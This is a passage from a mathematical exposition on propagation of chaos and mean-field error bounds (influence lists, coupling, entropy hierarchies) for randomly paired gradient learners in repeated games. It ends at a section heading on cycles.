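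If there is no inside pair, the k new strategies are a function of the current strategies of 2k different learners. The distribution of those 2k strategies is within e(2k, t) of a product. The same function turns an exact product of 2k copies of f_t into an exact product of k copies of f_{t+1}. Applying one function to two random inputs cannot increase the total variation distance between them, so the distance in this case is still at most e(2k, t). Together,

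e(k, t + 1) ≤ k(k − 1) / (2(N − 1)) + e(2k, t).

Applying the inequality repeatedly leads back to time 0, where the error is zero. For a pair, the successive steps contribute 1/(N − 1), 6/(N − 1), 28/(N − 1), 120/(N − 1) and so on. In general, e(k, t) is at most k² · 4ᵗ / (6(N − 1)), so for a fixed number of steps the error is of order 1/N. The single-learner distribution is exact after the first step, and from then on its error is at most that of a pair one step earlier.

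| Steps | Starting strategies that can affect a pair | Bound for a pair, N = 1,000 | The same with exact pairing probabilities | Bound for a pair, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.000007 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.000035 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.00016 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.00065 |
| 6 | 128 | 2.67 | 0.94 | 0.0027 |

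A total variation distance never exceeds 1, so with 1,000 learners the bound is uninformative from the sixth step on. Adding up the probabilities of all possible couples overstates the chance of an inside pair, but computing that chance exactly hardly improves the bound, as the fourth column shows. A larger population does not help much either, because each further step multiplies the bound by about four. A population a thousand times as large keeps the same accuracy for only five more steps.

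Kac's proof for his gas also separates meetings inside a group from meetings with outsiders. In Diez's presentation, each pair of particles collides at a rate proportional to 1/N. The first-order change in the distribution of s particles has one part with weight s/N, for collisions among the s, and another with weight (N − s)/N, which involves one outside particle. Each repetition of this calculation adds only one more outsider, and the proof uses a power series in time instead of induction over steps. The terms of the series converge to products as N grows, and the series converges over a short initial period.

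### Influence lists

Jin and Li (2020), in *On the mean field limit of the Random Batch Method*, prove a result for a closely related system. The random batch method simulates large numbers of interacting particles. At each time step it divides the particles into new random batches of p, and each particle interacts only with the others in its batch. For N particles, this takes on the order of N operations per time step, whereas computing all interactions takes on the order of N². With batches of two, the method is random pairing, and Jin and Li note that the symmetric Nanbu algorithm, an existing method for simulating flocks, is of this kind.

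The proof traces the influences on each particle back to the start. Each particle i has a list that at first contains only i. When p particles share a batch, each one's list becomes the union of their lists. After t steps, i's list contains every particle whose starting state could have affected i, directly or through others, and it has at most pᵗ entries.

Eight learners might pair up as 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 in the first step and as 1–5, 2–4, 3–7 and 6–8 in the second.

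| Learner | List after one step | List after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |

The lists of learners 1 and 3 have no entry in common, so their strategies are functions of separate sets of independent starting strategies and are therefore independent. Learners 1 and 4 have never met, but both their lists contain 1 and 2, so their strategies can be dependent. When two learners have disjoint lists, the other learners on those lists may still not be independent of each other. For example, learner 2 is on learner 1's list, learner 4 is on learner 3's list, and 2 and 4 have just played each other. Their encounter does not affect learners 1 and 3, because 1 met 2 and 3 met 4 before it took place.

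Jin and Li call a particle clean if the participants in every meeting that has affected it had disjoint lists. This is true exactly when its own list has the full pᵗ entries. If learner 1 meets learner 3 in the third step, their common list has eight entries and both are clean. If learner 2 meets learner 5 instead, their common list has only six entries, because learners 1 and 2 were already on both lists, so neither 2 nor 5 is clean.

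A clean particle has exactly the distribution that the mean-field equation predicts. Its partners were independent of it at each meeting, and so were their partners, so its history is the same in distribution as in an infinite population. If ε_t is the probability that a particle isn't clean after t steps, its actual distribution is therefore a mixture, with weight 1 − ε_t on the mean-field distribution and weight ε_t on some other one. The total variation distance between the actual and the mean-field distribution is at most ε_t. (Jin and Li have 2ε_t, since their distance is twice the one used here.)

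The remaining step is to bound ε_t. A particle is clean after the next step if all the members of its batch are clean now and their lists are disjoint. Each list has at most pᵗ entries, which does not depend on N, so the probability that two of them overlap is of order 1/N. By induction, ε_t is at most C/N for a constant C that depends on p and t. Jin and Li also bound the moments of the positions to turn this estimate into one about distances, because their particles move in an unbounded space and may be subject to noise. Strategies stay in a cube, so the proof for learners does not need moment bounds.

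For the pair distribution, both lists must be complete as well as disjoint. If they are only disjoint, the two learners are independent for that sequence of pairings, but their single-learner distributions may differ from one sequence to another. Averaging over the sequences then gives a mixture of products, which is generally not a product. Complete lists avoid this because every sequence that produces them leads to the same distribution f_t. The column with exact pairing probabilities gives the chance that two lists fail to be complete and disjoint.

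A learner's whole history of strategies up to step t also depends only on the starting strategies on its list. If two learners have complete and disjoint lists, their entire histories up to that step are therefore independent, and the same error bound applies. Chaintron and Diez (2021), in *Propagation of chaos*, call this the pathwise form of the property, in contrast to the pointwise form, which concerns one time at a time. Their review treats graphs of random interactions as a standard proof method for gases of Kac's type, and Diez traces the idea of a tree of collisions to Graham and Méléard (1997).

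### Independence imposed at each step

Jin and Li remark that chaos is "imposed" at every time step in their limit, whereas in the classical theory it propagates. In those classical systems, every particle exerts a weak force on every other at once. The total force on a particle is an average over N − 1 terms, so by the law of large numbers it is close to its expected value. Because no particle has much influence on any other, independent particles stay nearly independent, with a typical error of order 1/√N.

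Random pairing involves no such average within a step. A learner's next strategy depends on the one partner it happens to meet, and this remains random however large the population is. A large N only ensures that the partner's list has nothing in common with the learner's own. Jin and Li's limit model draws p independent particles from the current distribution and lets them interact, which makes them dependent. It then discards their joint distribution, keeps the new distribution of one particle, and draws p new independent particles from it for the next step.

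Independence between partners is a theorem for any fixed number of steps, although "imposed" could suggest an extra assumption like Boltzmann's about colliding molecules. Random pairing in a finite population gives each learner an independent partner, except with a probability of order 1/N. Two former partners remain dependent after they separate, but this has no further effect on either of them unless they meet again or their influence on other learners combines in a later pair. The population also remains chaotic in Kac's sense, because the error bound covers any fixed number of learners. Jin and Li's distinction is about the mechanism, and it explains why their error is of order 1/N instead of 1/√N.

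In the limit, the equations close, meaning that the single-particle distribution at one step determines the distribution at the next. One can therefore stop at any time and continue from that distribution alone. For finite N, one would also need the pair distribution, because the next step depends on it.

### A hundred thousand steps

Everything so far holds the number of steps fixed while N grows. Jin and Li point out that ε_t tends to 1 when N is fixed and the number of steps grows instead. With 1,000 learners in pairs, a clean learner's list would need 1,024 entries after ten steps, so nobody is clean from the tenth step on. After about 15 steps, practically every list contains the whole population.

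McAvoy and colleagues' simulations run for about 100,000 steps, or about a million with uniformly distributed starts. Their equation for an infinite population describes learners who never meet the same partner twice, but in 100,000 steps with 999 possible partners, two given learners meet about 100 times. The error bound would be small after that many steps only if N had about 60,000 digits.

Passing to continuous time makes the mismatch worse, because a period of length T contains T/η learning steps, which grows without limit as η shrinks. The derivation takes N to infinity first and then η to zero, so it does not justify expecting a small error at time 100 for a population of 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.001.

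Learners can be nearly independent even when the bound is empty. Suppose a learner cooperates only if both partners cooperated in the previous step. It then cooperates after t steps only if everyone on its list cooperated at the start, and after six steps the probability of this is well below one in a million. Practically all learners defect, both in the actual population and in the mean-field equation, so the true error for a pair is tiny although the bound exceeds 1. The bound is so large because the counting treats every shared entry on two lists as making the learners completely dependent, when a shared entry only makes dependence possible.

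With a small learning rate, one encounter changes a strategy only slightly, which the lists do not reflect. Jin and Li attribute the random batch method's practical success to averaging over many time steps, and say their own theorem covers a regime far before that averaging sets in. They left open how quickly the dependence between particles with overlapping lists fades. *Mean field error estimate of the random batch method* (Huang, Jin and Li, 2024) and *Propagation of chaos and approximation error of random batch particle system* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2025) partly answer this question by bounding the error without requiring disjoint lists. Both results require every particle to receive its own independent noise at all times. McAvoy and colleagues' gradient learners receive no such noise, and after the initial draw the only randomness in their model is the choice of partners.

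## How small steps and averaging limit the error at a fixed time

Influence lists don't reflect how little a single encounter changes a strategy. With a learning rate of 0.001, a learner whose gradient is about 1 needs hundreds of encounters to change much. After 1,000 steps in a population of 1,000, it has met about 630 different partners, and their combined effect is close to that of meeting an average partner every time. This average varies much less from learner to learner, and from run to run, than a single partner's strategy does.

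Let T = nη be the time after n steps. At any fixed T, real learners stay close to independent ones if η is small and N is large, even when every influence list has long been full.

### The coupling proof for diffusions

McKean devised the argument for diffusions. N particles move according to

dXᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ b(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) dt + dWᵢ.

The first term is the average of the pushes b that the particles exert on particle i. The second, dWᵢ, is noise made up of tiny random kicks that are independent from one particle to another.

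A coupling runs two random systems on the same random inputs, so that one can compare them run by run. Here each real particle gets a comparison particle X̄ᵢ with the same start and the same kicks:

dX̄ᵢ = ∫ b(X̄ᵢ, y) f_t(dy) dt + dWᵢ,

where f_t is the distribution of X̄ᵢ itself. Comparison particles do not interact. Each is a function of its own start and its own noise, so they are exactly independent if the starts are. It remains to show that Xᵢ stays near X̄ᵢ.

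Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the noise, so the gap changes only because the pushes differ. To bound that difference, we add and subtract the average push (1/N) Σⱼ b(X̄ᵢ, X̄ⱼ) that the comparison particles would exert on X̄ᵢ.

The real push differs from the inserted one only because of gaps that already exist. If moving either particle changes b by at most κ times the distance moved, the two pushes differ by at most κ times the sum of particle i's own gap and the average gap.

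The inserted push differs from the mean-field push by a sampling error. Given X̄ᵢ, the terms b(X̄ᵢ, X̄ⱼ) for different j are independent, and for j ≠ i their mean is the mean-field push. Squaring the sum of N deviations gives N² products, all but N of which have expectation zero. Dividing by N² leaves a mean squared sampling error of order 1/N.

The mean squared gap therefore starts at zero and grows at a rate of at most a constant times itself plus a term of order 1/N. Grönwall's inequality turns this into a bound. If u(0) = 0 and u′ ≤ au + c, then u(T) ≤ c(e^{aT} − 1)/a. The result is

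E|Xᵢ − X̄ᵢ|² ≤ (C/N) e^{CT}.

McKean constructed the limit by comparing the N particles with a larger system that shared their initial states and noise, then letting the larger system grow. Sznitman's *Topics in propagation of chaos* (1991) takes the limit as known and compares the particles with it directly. This version is shorter and has become the usual one.

The method also works for many other systems. *Well-posedness and propagation of chaos for multi-agent models with strategies* (2025) applies it to noisy agents whose state includes a strategy. *Propagation of chaos and moderate interaction for a piecewise deterministic system* (2019) treats particles that change orientation in sudden jumps. In that paper, the real and comparison particles jump at the same times, and the proof bounds the gap after each jump by the gap after the previous one plus a small error. Learners who update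 in steps need this kind of step-by-step bound.

### The same proof for gradient learners

Write g(s, s′) for the gradient ∇ₛπ(s, s′). Suppose that its length is at most B and that it changes by at most κ times the distance that either strategy moves. In one step, learner i meets a random partner j:

sᵢ → proj( sᵢ + η g(sᵢ, sⱼ) ).

Its comparison learner has the same starting strategy but responds to the average partner:

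s̄ᵢ → proj( s̄ᵢ + η v(s̄ᵢ) ), with v(s) = ∫ g(s, y) f(dy),

where f is the current distribution of a comparison learner. Let dₙ be the mean squared gap E|sᵢ − s̄ᵢ|² after n steps. By exchangeability it is the same for every learner, and d₀ = 0.

Clipping two numbers to the interval [0, 1] never moves them further apart, so clipping two strategies to the cube never increases their distance. Dropping the projections can therefore only enlarge the gap, and expanding the square gives

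new squared gap ≤ |sᵢ − s̄ᵢ|² + 2η (sᵢ − s̄ᵢ) · (g(sᵢ, sⱼ) − v(s̄ᵢ)) + η² |g(sᵢ, sⱼ) − v(s̄ᵢ)|².

The last term is at most 4B²η². Because it contains η squared, it adds up to only 4B²Tη over the T/η steps.

In the middle term, the partner j appears only inside g. The gap sᵢ − s̄ᵢ is fixed before the pairing is drawn, and the draw is independent of it. Averaging over the draw therefore replaces g(sᵢ, sⱼ) with the mean of the gradients against all N − 1 possible partners. To first order in η, the expected squared gap changes as if the learner had followed this mean gradient instead of the gradient against its one actual partner.

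From here the argument is the one for diffusions. Replacing real learners by comparison learners inside that mean costs at most 4κη dₙ. The remaining sampling error costs at most η(dₙ + B²/(N − 1)). Altogether,

dₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 + (4κ + 1)η) dₙ + η B² (4η + 1/(N − 1)),

and after n = T/η steps

dₙ ≤ B² · (e^{(4κ+1)T} − 1)/(4κ + 1) · (4η + 1/(N − 1)).

The bound is thus a constant times e^{CT}(η + 1/N). The number of steps enters only through T, so halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps does not increase the bound. The comparison learners still move in small steps, and replacing these with the continuous flow of the mean-field equation adds another squared gap of order η. Since the comparison learners average over partners before they clip, the proof also confirms that averaging should come before clipping at the faces of the cube.

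Gradient learners have no noise of their own, and the random pairing affects the real learners but not their comparison learners. A comparison learner therefore depends only on its starting strategy, so all the independence in the limit comes from the initial draw of strategies.

### How closely pairs factorise

The typical gap between a real and a comparison learner is of order √(η + 1/N), the square root of the bound, but pairs factorise more accurately than that. Let G be the average probability of cooperating in the first round over the real learners, and Ḡ the same average over the comparison learners. The comparison learners are independent, so the variance of Ḡ is at most 1/(4N). The mean squared difference between G and Ḡ is at most dₙ, so Var(G) ≤ 2dₙ + 1/(2N). In an exchangeable population, the covariance between two learners is at most N/(N − 1) times Var(G) and at least −1/(4(N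 − 1)). The covariance is therefore of order η + 1/N. In a one-round game, this covariance is the whole error of the product form.

One game can be solved completely. Let a strategy be a single number x between 0 and 1, and let the payoff be −(x − y)²/2, so that learners do best by matching their partners. The gradient is y − x, and each learner moves a fraction η of the way towards its partner. No clipping is necessary. If the starting strategies are independent with variance V, then for small η and large N

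mean squared gap ≈ V · ( η T e^{−2T} + (1 − e^{−T})²/N ).

The term with η arises because the partners a learner happens to draw differ from average ones. The term with 1/N arises because the average of the starting strategies in a given run differs a little from its expected value, which shifts every learner. Both terms of the general bound therefore reflect real effects and are not artefacts of the proof.

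With uniform starts (V = 1/12), N = 1,000, η = 0.001 and T = 1, the mean squared gap is 0.000045, so a typical gap is 0.0067. The covariance between two learners is about V(1 − e^{−2T})/(N − 1), or 0.00007. These numbers hold after 1,000 steps, whereas the bound from influence lists was already uninformative at the sixth step. The general coupling bound, with B = κ = 1, gives 0.15 for the mean squared gap. This is about 3,000 times too large, but still below 1.

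### Very long repeated games

In a repeated game, the constants B and κ depend on how many rounds the partners play. A small change in one probability can alter every later round, so the gradient can be of order 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the probability that the game continues after each round. The gradient's rate of change can be of order 1/(1 − λ)².

Two tit-for-tat players reach these orders. They cooperate in every round, but if one of them defects once, they take turns defecting from then on, and the average payoff drops from 3 to about 2.5. Suppose one learner cooperates after mutual cooperation with probability 1 − ε instead of 1. In the prisoner's dilemma of McAvoy and colleagues, its expected payoff is then

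W + (3 − W)(1 − λ)/(1 − λ + λε), with W = 5/(1 + λ).

Differentiating once gives a component of the gradient, and differentiating twice gives a lower bound for κ.

| Average number of rounds | Gradient component at ε = 0 | Its rate of change | Move in one step with η = 0.001, before clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 60 | 0.0033 |
| 100 | 48 | 9,600 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100,000,000 | 5 |

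With ten rounds, the factor e^{(4κ+1)T} already exceeds 10¹⁰⁰ at T = 1. With the 10,000 rounds that McAvoy and colleagues use, the bound is uninformative from the first step. The assumption of small steps also fails near this corner of the cube, because a single encounter could move a learner right across it. The theorem still holds for any fixed λ below 1 as η shrinks and N grows, but it gives no useful error bound for their simulations.

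For most pairs of strategies the gradient is much smaller. It becomes large when both partners reciprocate almost perfectly and so almost never forgive a defection. McAvoy and colleagues use a simplified payoff for learners who react only to the partner's last move. In the limit of infinitely long games, this payoff is undefined when both partners play tit-for-tat, and their numerical scheme avoids evaluating it there. Learners may still come close to that point. In the numerical solution, part of the population stays near tit-for-tat while most learners drift towards defection, and these reciprocators later draw the others back to cooperation. By the end, the reciprocators have become somewhat forgiving, which makes the gradient smaller again. Proving a realistic error bound would require showing how rarely two nearly perfect reciprocators meet.

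Mistakes would also limit the error. If every action's probability had to stay between 0.1 and 0.9, each of the four outcomes of a round would have probability at least 0.01, whatever had happened before. The effect of one altered action would then shrink by at least 4% per round and last about 25 rounds at most, however long the game.

### The hierarchy method

The coupling gap applies to each particle separately, so the squared gaps for k particles sum to order k/N. For a long time, the best general bounds on the total variation distance between the joint distribution of k particles and the product form were of order √(k/N). Jabir (2019), in *Rate of propagation of chaos for diffusive stochastic particle systems*, proved a bound of this order for a broad class of noisy systems and called it optimal. Lacker (2021), in *Hierarchies, entropy, and quantitative propagation of chaos for mean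 field diffusions*, improved the order to k/N.

The older entropy proofs first show that the relative entropy of all N particles with respect to the product form stays of order 1 as N grows. They then assign a group of k particles its proportional share, k/N. But the dependence is mainly pairwise. If every pair has a correlation of order 1/N, each pair contributes entropy of order 1/N², and all the pairs together contribute order 1. A group of k contains only about k²/N² of the pairs, so its true share is much smaller than k/N.

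Lacker obtains the smaller share by working on groups directly. Let H_k be the relative entropy of k particles with respect to k independent mean-field particles. The equation for k particles involves one additional particle, and the entropies satisfy

dH_k/dt ≤ M k(k − 1)²/(N − 1)² + αk (H_{k+1} − H_k).

The first term accounts for interactions inside the group. Each of the k particles is pushed by the k − 1 others in the group, each with weight 1/(N − 1), and M bounds the mean squared deviation of a single push from its average.

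The second term accounts for the particles outside the group of k. By exchangeability they all push alike, so it is enough to consider one. This particle would add no error if it were independent of the group and had the mean-field distribution. Its departure from that case is measured by the relative entropy between its actual distribution, given the positions of the k, and the mean-field distribution. Averaged over those positions, this entropy is exactly H_{k+1} − H_k. The constant α converts it into a difference in pushes. If no push exceeds β in size and the noise has unit strength, α can be taken to be 2β².

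The inequality bounds each level by the next, up to level N, where only a crude bound of order N is available. This crude bound enters with an exponentially small weight, because passing from level k to level k + 1 takes a time of about 1/(αk), so within time T the relevant levels reach only about k e^{αT}. For random pairing, the corresponding group grew to k · 2^{T/η}, because it doubled at every encounter, however weak the encounter was. The entropy hierarchy instead takes the strength of interactions into account.

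A first pass gives H_k of order k³/N², and a second pass improves this to k²/N². The extra factor of k in the first pass arises because the first term treats the k − 1 pushes on a particle as if they all pointed the same way. For independent particles, the products of different pushes average out. The first pass shows that any three particles are nearly independent, so Lacker can use most of this cancellation in the second.

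No better order is possible in general. In Lacker's example, particles start at zero, receive independent Gaussian noise and are pushed in the direction opposite to the population average. This average has variance of order 1/N and acts on every particle, so each pair has a correlation of order 1/N. For k particles, the squared distance from the product form is then of order k²/N².

Lacker's constants are explicit. For independent starts and pushes of size at most β, with N at least 6e^{αT}, the total variation distance for k particles is at most √C · k/N, apart from the exponentially small term, where

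C = 8(1 + α)αT e^{6αT}.

With β = 1/2 and T = 1, this gives 22/N for a pair, or 0.022 for 1,000 particles. With β = 1, it gives about 5,600/N, or about 5.6 for 1,000 particles and 0.56 for 10,000. Halving the strength of the noise has the same effect as doubling β, since only their ratio matters.

### General dependence on the population

In Lacker's basic model, the total push on a particle is the average of the pushes from other individual particles. Learners may respond to the population in more complex ways, such as by comparing their payoff with the population's median. Arnese and Lacker's k²/N² bound, from March 2026, applies when the push V is a general smooth function of the empirical distribution. It holds for the particles' whole paths as well as at a fixed time.

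Arnese and Lacker expand V around the mean-field distribution. The first-order term is an average of individual contributions, so the hierarchy method applies to it. The remainder's expected contribution to the growth of entropy has to be of order 1/N², but standard estimates give only 1/N. They reach 1/N² by using the fact that the remainder has no first-order part. The proof requires V to have six bounded derivatives with respect to both the particle's position and the population's distribution, although in one dimension two derivatives with respect to the distribution suffice. They do not think six is the minimum.

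Their counterexample shows that some smoothness is necessary. All particles start at zero in d-dimensional space and receive independent noise. Without interaction, their distribution at time t would be a Gaussian with variance t in each direction. The interaction makes every particle also drift in one fixed direction, at a speed equal to the distance between the empirical distribution and that Gaussian. In the mean-field limit the distance is zero, so no particle drifts. But N points can't match a smooth Gaussian exactly. In d dimensions the distance is always at least of order N^{−1/d}, so every particle drifts in every run.

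The relative entropy of even a single particle is then at least of order N^{−2/d}. A memory-one strategy has five probabilities, so d = 5. For N = 1,000, N^{−2/5} is about 0.06, whereas 1/N² is 0.000001. The distance changes gradually with the empirical distribution but has a kink at zero. When V is smooth, chance deviations of the population in opposite directions push the particle in opposite directions, so their effects largely cancel. With a distance, they don't cancel, because it is positive whichever way the population deviates.

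The requirement is much weaker for averages of individual pushes. Lacker's theorem covers even discontinuous pushes, as long as they are bounded. Abrupt reactions to a partner's strategy are therefore less of a problem than abrupt reactions to the state of the whole population.

### Noisy learners under random pairing

These hierarchy results describe particles that feel everyone at once. Li and colleagues adapted the method to noisy particles in random batches, which are redrawn after every time step τ. With batches of two, τ plays the role of the learning rate. They compare the batch system with the mean-field equation for continuous time and obtain

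H_k ≤ C T e^{CT} ( k²/N² + kτ² ).

The total variation distance is correspondingly of order k/N + √k · τ.

The difficulty is that a particle's position within a time step already depends on the partner it has just drawn. Li and colleagues deal with this by constructing a second pairing from the first. For a chosen particle i, they keep the pairing with probability 1/(N − 1) and otherwise let i exchange partners with a random particle outside its pair. The altered pairing is also uniformly random, and i's original partner is independent of it and equally likely to be any of the other N − 1 particles. They can therefore average i's push over the whole population while using the altered pairing to describe the particles. Within one step, the positions under the two pairings differ by order τ, which contributes τ² to the entropy.

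The coupling bound has η where this bound has τ². A coupling follows individual paths, and the random draw of partners makes a learner's path deviate from its comparison path by about √η. Relative entropy compares distributions, which change much less than individual paths do under these random deviations. For the matching learners above, the draw of partners raises the variance of a strategy by about VηTe^{−2T}. In a smooth noisy system, a change of order η in the distribution produces a relative entropy of order η².

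McAvoy and colleagues' learners don't meet several conditions of these sharper theorems. In particular, all the entropy arguments need noise, and these learners have none. If matching learners start at 0 or 1 with equal probability, for example, the comparison learners occupy only two points at any later time. The real learners are close to these points but hardly ever exactly on them, so the total variation distance is almost 1 and the relative entropy is infinite, even though the gaps are tiny.

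Clipping is another obstacle, since the theorems concern particles that move in unbounded space. Li and colleagues also require a starting density with finite Fisher information, which rules out jumps and spikes. The uniform distribution on the cube and the arcsine distribution both fail this condition. For a fixed λ below 1 the selfish learners' gradient is smooth, so smoothness affects only the constants. The coupling proof allows clipping and needs neither noise nor a smooth starting distribution, so its bounds are the ones that apply to these learners.

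### The rates in numbers

The table uses two particles or learners, T = 1 and a learning rate or time step of 0.001. Any constant left out of a row depends on the interaction and on T, and generally grows exponentially with T.

| Quantity | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling: typical gap, √(η + 1/N) | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.033 | left out |
| Matching learners: typical gap | 0.019 | 0.0067 | 0.0038 | included |
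| Matching learners: covariance of a pair | 0.0007 | 0.00007 | 0.000007 | included |
| Older total variation rate, √(k/N) | 0.14 | 0.045 | 0.014 | left out |
| Lacker's total variation rate, k/N | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | left out |
| Lacker's bound with β = 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.022 | 0.0022 | included |
| Li and colleagues' rate, k/N + √k · τ | 0.021 | 0.0034 | 0.0016 | left out |

With a fixed learning rate, enlarging the population eventually does little to reduce the typical gap. In the coupling bound, η and 1/N are equal at N = 1,000, the population size McAvoy and colleagues chose for η = 0.001. Ten times as many learners would reduce the gap by only about a quarter, unless η also became smaller. The covariance of the matching learners still falls in proportion to 1/N, because the randomness of the draws moves each learner separately and adds almost nothing that two given learners share.

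## What happens to independence over long times

The fixed-time error bounds don't tell us what happens when N stays fixed and time grows. The order in which N and time go to infinity can matter a great deal. In the example below, any two learners are independent at every step if N goes to infinity first, but they end up perfectly correlated if time goes to infinity first.

### Learners who average

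The matching learners, whose payoff is −(x − y)²/2, are simple enough to follow for ever. At each random pairing, both partners move a fraction η of the way towards each other:

x′ = (1 − η)x + ηy,  y′ = (1 − η)y + ηx.

Let V be the variance of one learner's strategy, C the covariance between two given learners, and a = 2η(1 − η). A learner's new strategy mixes two old ones, so

V′ = (1 − η)²V + η²V + 2η(1 − η)C = V − a(V − C).

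For the covariance there are two cases. With probability 1/(N − 1) the two learners meet each other, and their new covariance is (1 − a)C + aV. Otherwise they meet different partners. Their new strategies then mix the old strategies of four different learners, any two of whom have covariance C, so the covariance stays at C. Together,

C′ = C + a(V − C)/(N − 1).

Subtracting the two equations shows that V − C shrinks by the same factor at every step, r = 1 − aN/(N − 1). With starting values V₀ and C₀, the solution is

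C_t = C₀ + (V₀ − C₀)(1 − rᵗ)/N,

V_t = C_t + (V₀ − C₀)rᵗ.

For N = 1,000, η = 0.1 and independent starts (C₀ = 0), this gives the following values, with variance and covariance in units of V₀.

| Steps | Variance | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.138 | 0.00086 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.0198 | 0.00098 | 0.05 |
| 35 | 0.00195 | 0.00100 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.00105 | 0.00100 | 0.95 |

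The covariance never exceeds V₀/N, but the correlation tends to 1. Each meeting leaves the sum of the two strategies unchanged, so the population's mean never changes. All learners converge to that mean, which differs from run to run by about √(V₀/N). In the mean-field equation, they converge to the expected value, which is the same in every run.

The correlation reaches one half when rᵗ = 1/(N + 1). This takes about 35 steps for a thousand learners and 70 for a million, since squaring the population size only doubles the time.

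### What covariance and correlation tell a modeller

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the product form's error in the mean payoff equals the covariance, and V₀ is at most 1/4. With 1,000 averaging learners, the product form therefore gives the mean payoff to within 0.00025 at every step, even when the correlation is close to 1.

The correlation measures the covariance relative to the remaining variance, and it matters when the quantity of interest is itself shrinking. In the matching game, the true mean payoff is −(V − C), whereas the product of the actual single-learner distributions gives −V. The product form gives twice the true loss after 35 steps and about 22 times the true loss after 50. Both losses are tiny by then, but the product form would badly mislead someone who wants to know how well the learners have coordinated.

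The mean-field equation is much more accurate here. It predicts a loss of V₀(1 − a)ᵗ, which is only about 1% too large after 50 steps. The actual single-learner distribution includes the variation of the population's mean between runs, which doesn't affect the distance between two learners in the same run. The mean-field equation leaves out both this variation and the covariance it causes, and the two omissions nearly cancel.

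The total variation distance between the pair distribution and its product form behaves like the correlation. If the starting strategies have a continuous distribution, the pair distribution eventually concentrates where the two strategies are equal, and this distance tends to 1. So for these learners, no total variation bound that shrinks with N holds at all times, although a bound on the covariance does hold.

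By the formula for C_t, the covariance starts at C₀ and never decreases. In an infinite population it stays at C₀ while the variance shrinks towards it, so the correlation rises. If the starting correlation is 0.1 and η is 0.1, the correlation is 0.45 after ten steps and 0.85 after twenty. Meeting new random partners can't remove a covariance that comes from the population's mean, because no meeting changes that mean.

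### Bounds that hold at all times

Dependence persists among the averaging learners because nothing pulls their mean back. Suppose that after each meeting every learner also moves a fraction δ of the way towards a fixed value and receives its own random shock with variance σ². (Ignore the limits on strategies for the moment.) The variance W of the population's mean then follows

W′ = (1 − δ)²W + σ²/N.

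Without the pull, W grows by σ²/N at every step. Averaging keeps the learners near each other while their mean moves randomly. With N = 1,000, η = 0.1 and identical starting strategies, the correlation reaches one half after about 5,600 steps. With a pull of δ = 0.1, the correlation settles at about 0.0008, and the contribution of any starting covariance shrinks by 19% per step.

The same change extends the coupling proof to long times. In the fixed-time proof, the mean squared gap u between real and comparison learners satisfied u′ ≤ au + K/N, which allows u to grow exponentially. If the dynamics pulls strategies together strongly enough to give u′ ≤ −cu + K/N with c > 0, then u never exceeds K/(cN), because old errors fade as new ones arise.

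Arnese and Lacker give conditions under which their sharp bound holds at all times. Let b(x, μ) be the push on a particle at x in a population with distribution μ. Their monotonicity condition requires a λ > 0 such that, for all random positions X and Y with distributions μ and ν,

E[(b(X, μ) − b(Y, ν)) · (X − Y)] ≤ −λ E|X − Y|².

In other words, two mean-field populations that receive the same noise must approach each other at a rate of at least λ. Pure averaging does not meet this condition. If one population is a copy of the other with every particle shifted by the same distance, the same force acts on each particle and its copy, so the distance between the populations does not change. For pairwise forces, the condition holds if the confining potential is strongly convex and the interaction potential is convex.

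The result also requires weak interaction: the push must change by less than λ/√3, or about 0.58λ, for each unit of distance that the population moves. Under these conditions, and with noise on every particle, the relative entropy of k particles with respect to the product form stays of order k²/N², with a constant independent of time. This bound applies at each single time, whereas the fixed-time theorem covers whole paths.

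The second condition is stricter than the averaging particles require. In continuous time, with averaging of strength 1 and a pull of strength δ towards a fixed value, λ equals δ, so the theorem needs δ > 1.73. But the system is linear, and solving it directly shows that the correlation stays of order 1/N for any positive δ. Arnese and Lacker doubt that weak interaction is necessary once monotonicity holds. Whether the sharp rate holds at all times without weak interaction is an open question even for pairwise forces, although a recent proof removes the condition for systems already in equilibrium.

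Confinement also helps in the random batch method, but it does not keep the error estimate small over long times. Jin and Li assume that the outside force draws any two particles together at a rate r greater than 2L, where L bounds how fast the interaction changes with distance. Their limit model then converges exponentially fast to a single long-run distribution, whatever its starting distribution. Strong confinement also stops the constants in their error estimate from growing with time. But the estimate still contains the probability that a particle's influence list has repeated entries, which tends to 1 over time for fixed N.

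A population can have an all-time bound without confinement if its movement dies down. In consensus-based optimisation, particles search for the lowest point of a function. Each is drawn towards an average of all positions, weighted towards low points, and receives noise in proportion to its distance from that average. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for Second-Order Consensus-Based Optimization* (Ha, Hoffmann and Kim, 2026) treats a version in which these forces act on the particles' velocities. As with the averaging learners, the interaction depends only on relative positions, so nothing damps a shift of the whole population. The particles still gather exponentially fast, and as their spread shrinks, so do the noise and the errors it contributes to.

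Ha and colleagues therefore separate the common shift from the particles' relative movements and show that the relative movements decay. For J particles, and under restrictions on the function and the parameters, the mean squared gap to the comparison particles is at most C/J at all times. This result bounds only distances, and the example of the averaging learners shows that the correlation can be near 1 even when distances are small, once everyone has gathered in one place.

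The selfish learners of McAvoy and colleagues satisfy neither set of conditions, because they have no noise of their own and their dynamics isn't monotone. A population of unconditional defectors and a population of tit-for-tat players both stay unchanged, because clipping cancels every change that their gradients would produce. If the dynamics were monotone, the two populations would have to approach each other.

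### Cycles and the decoupling assumption

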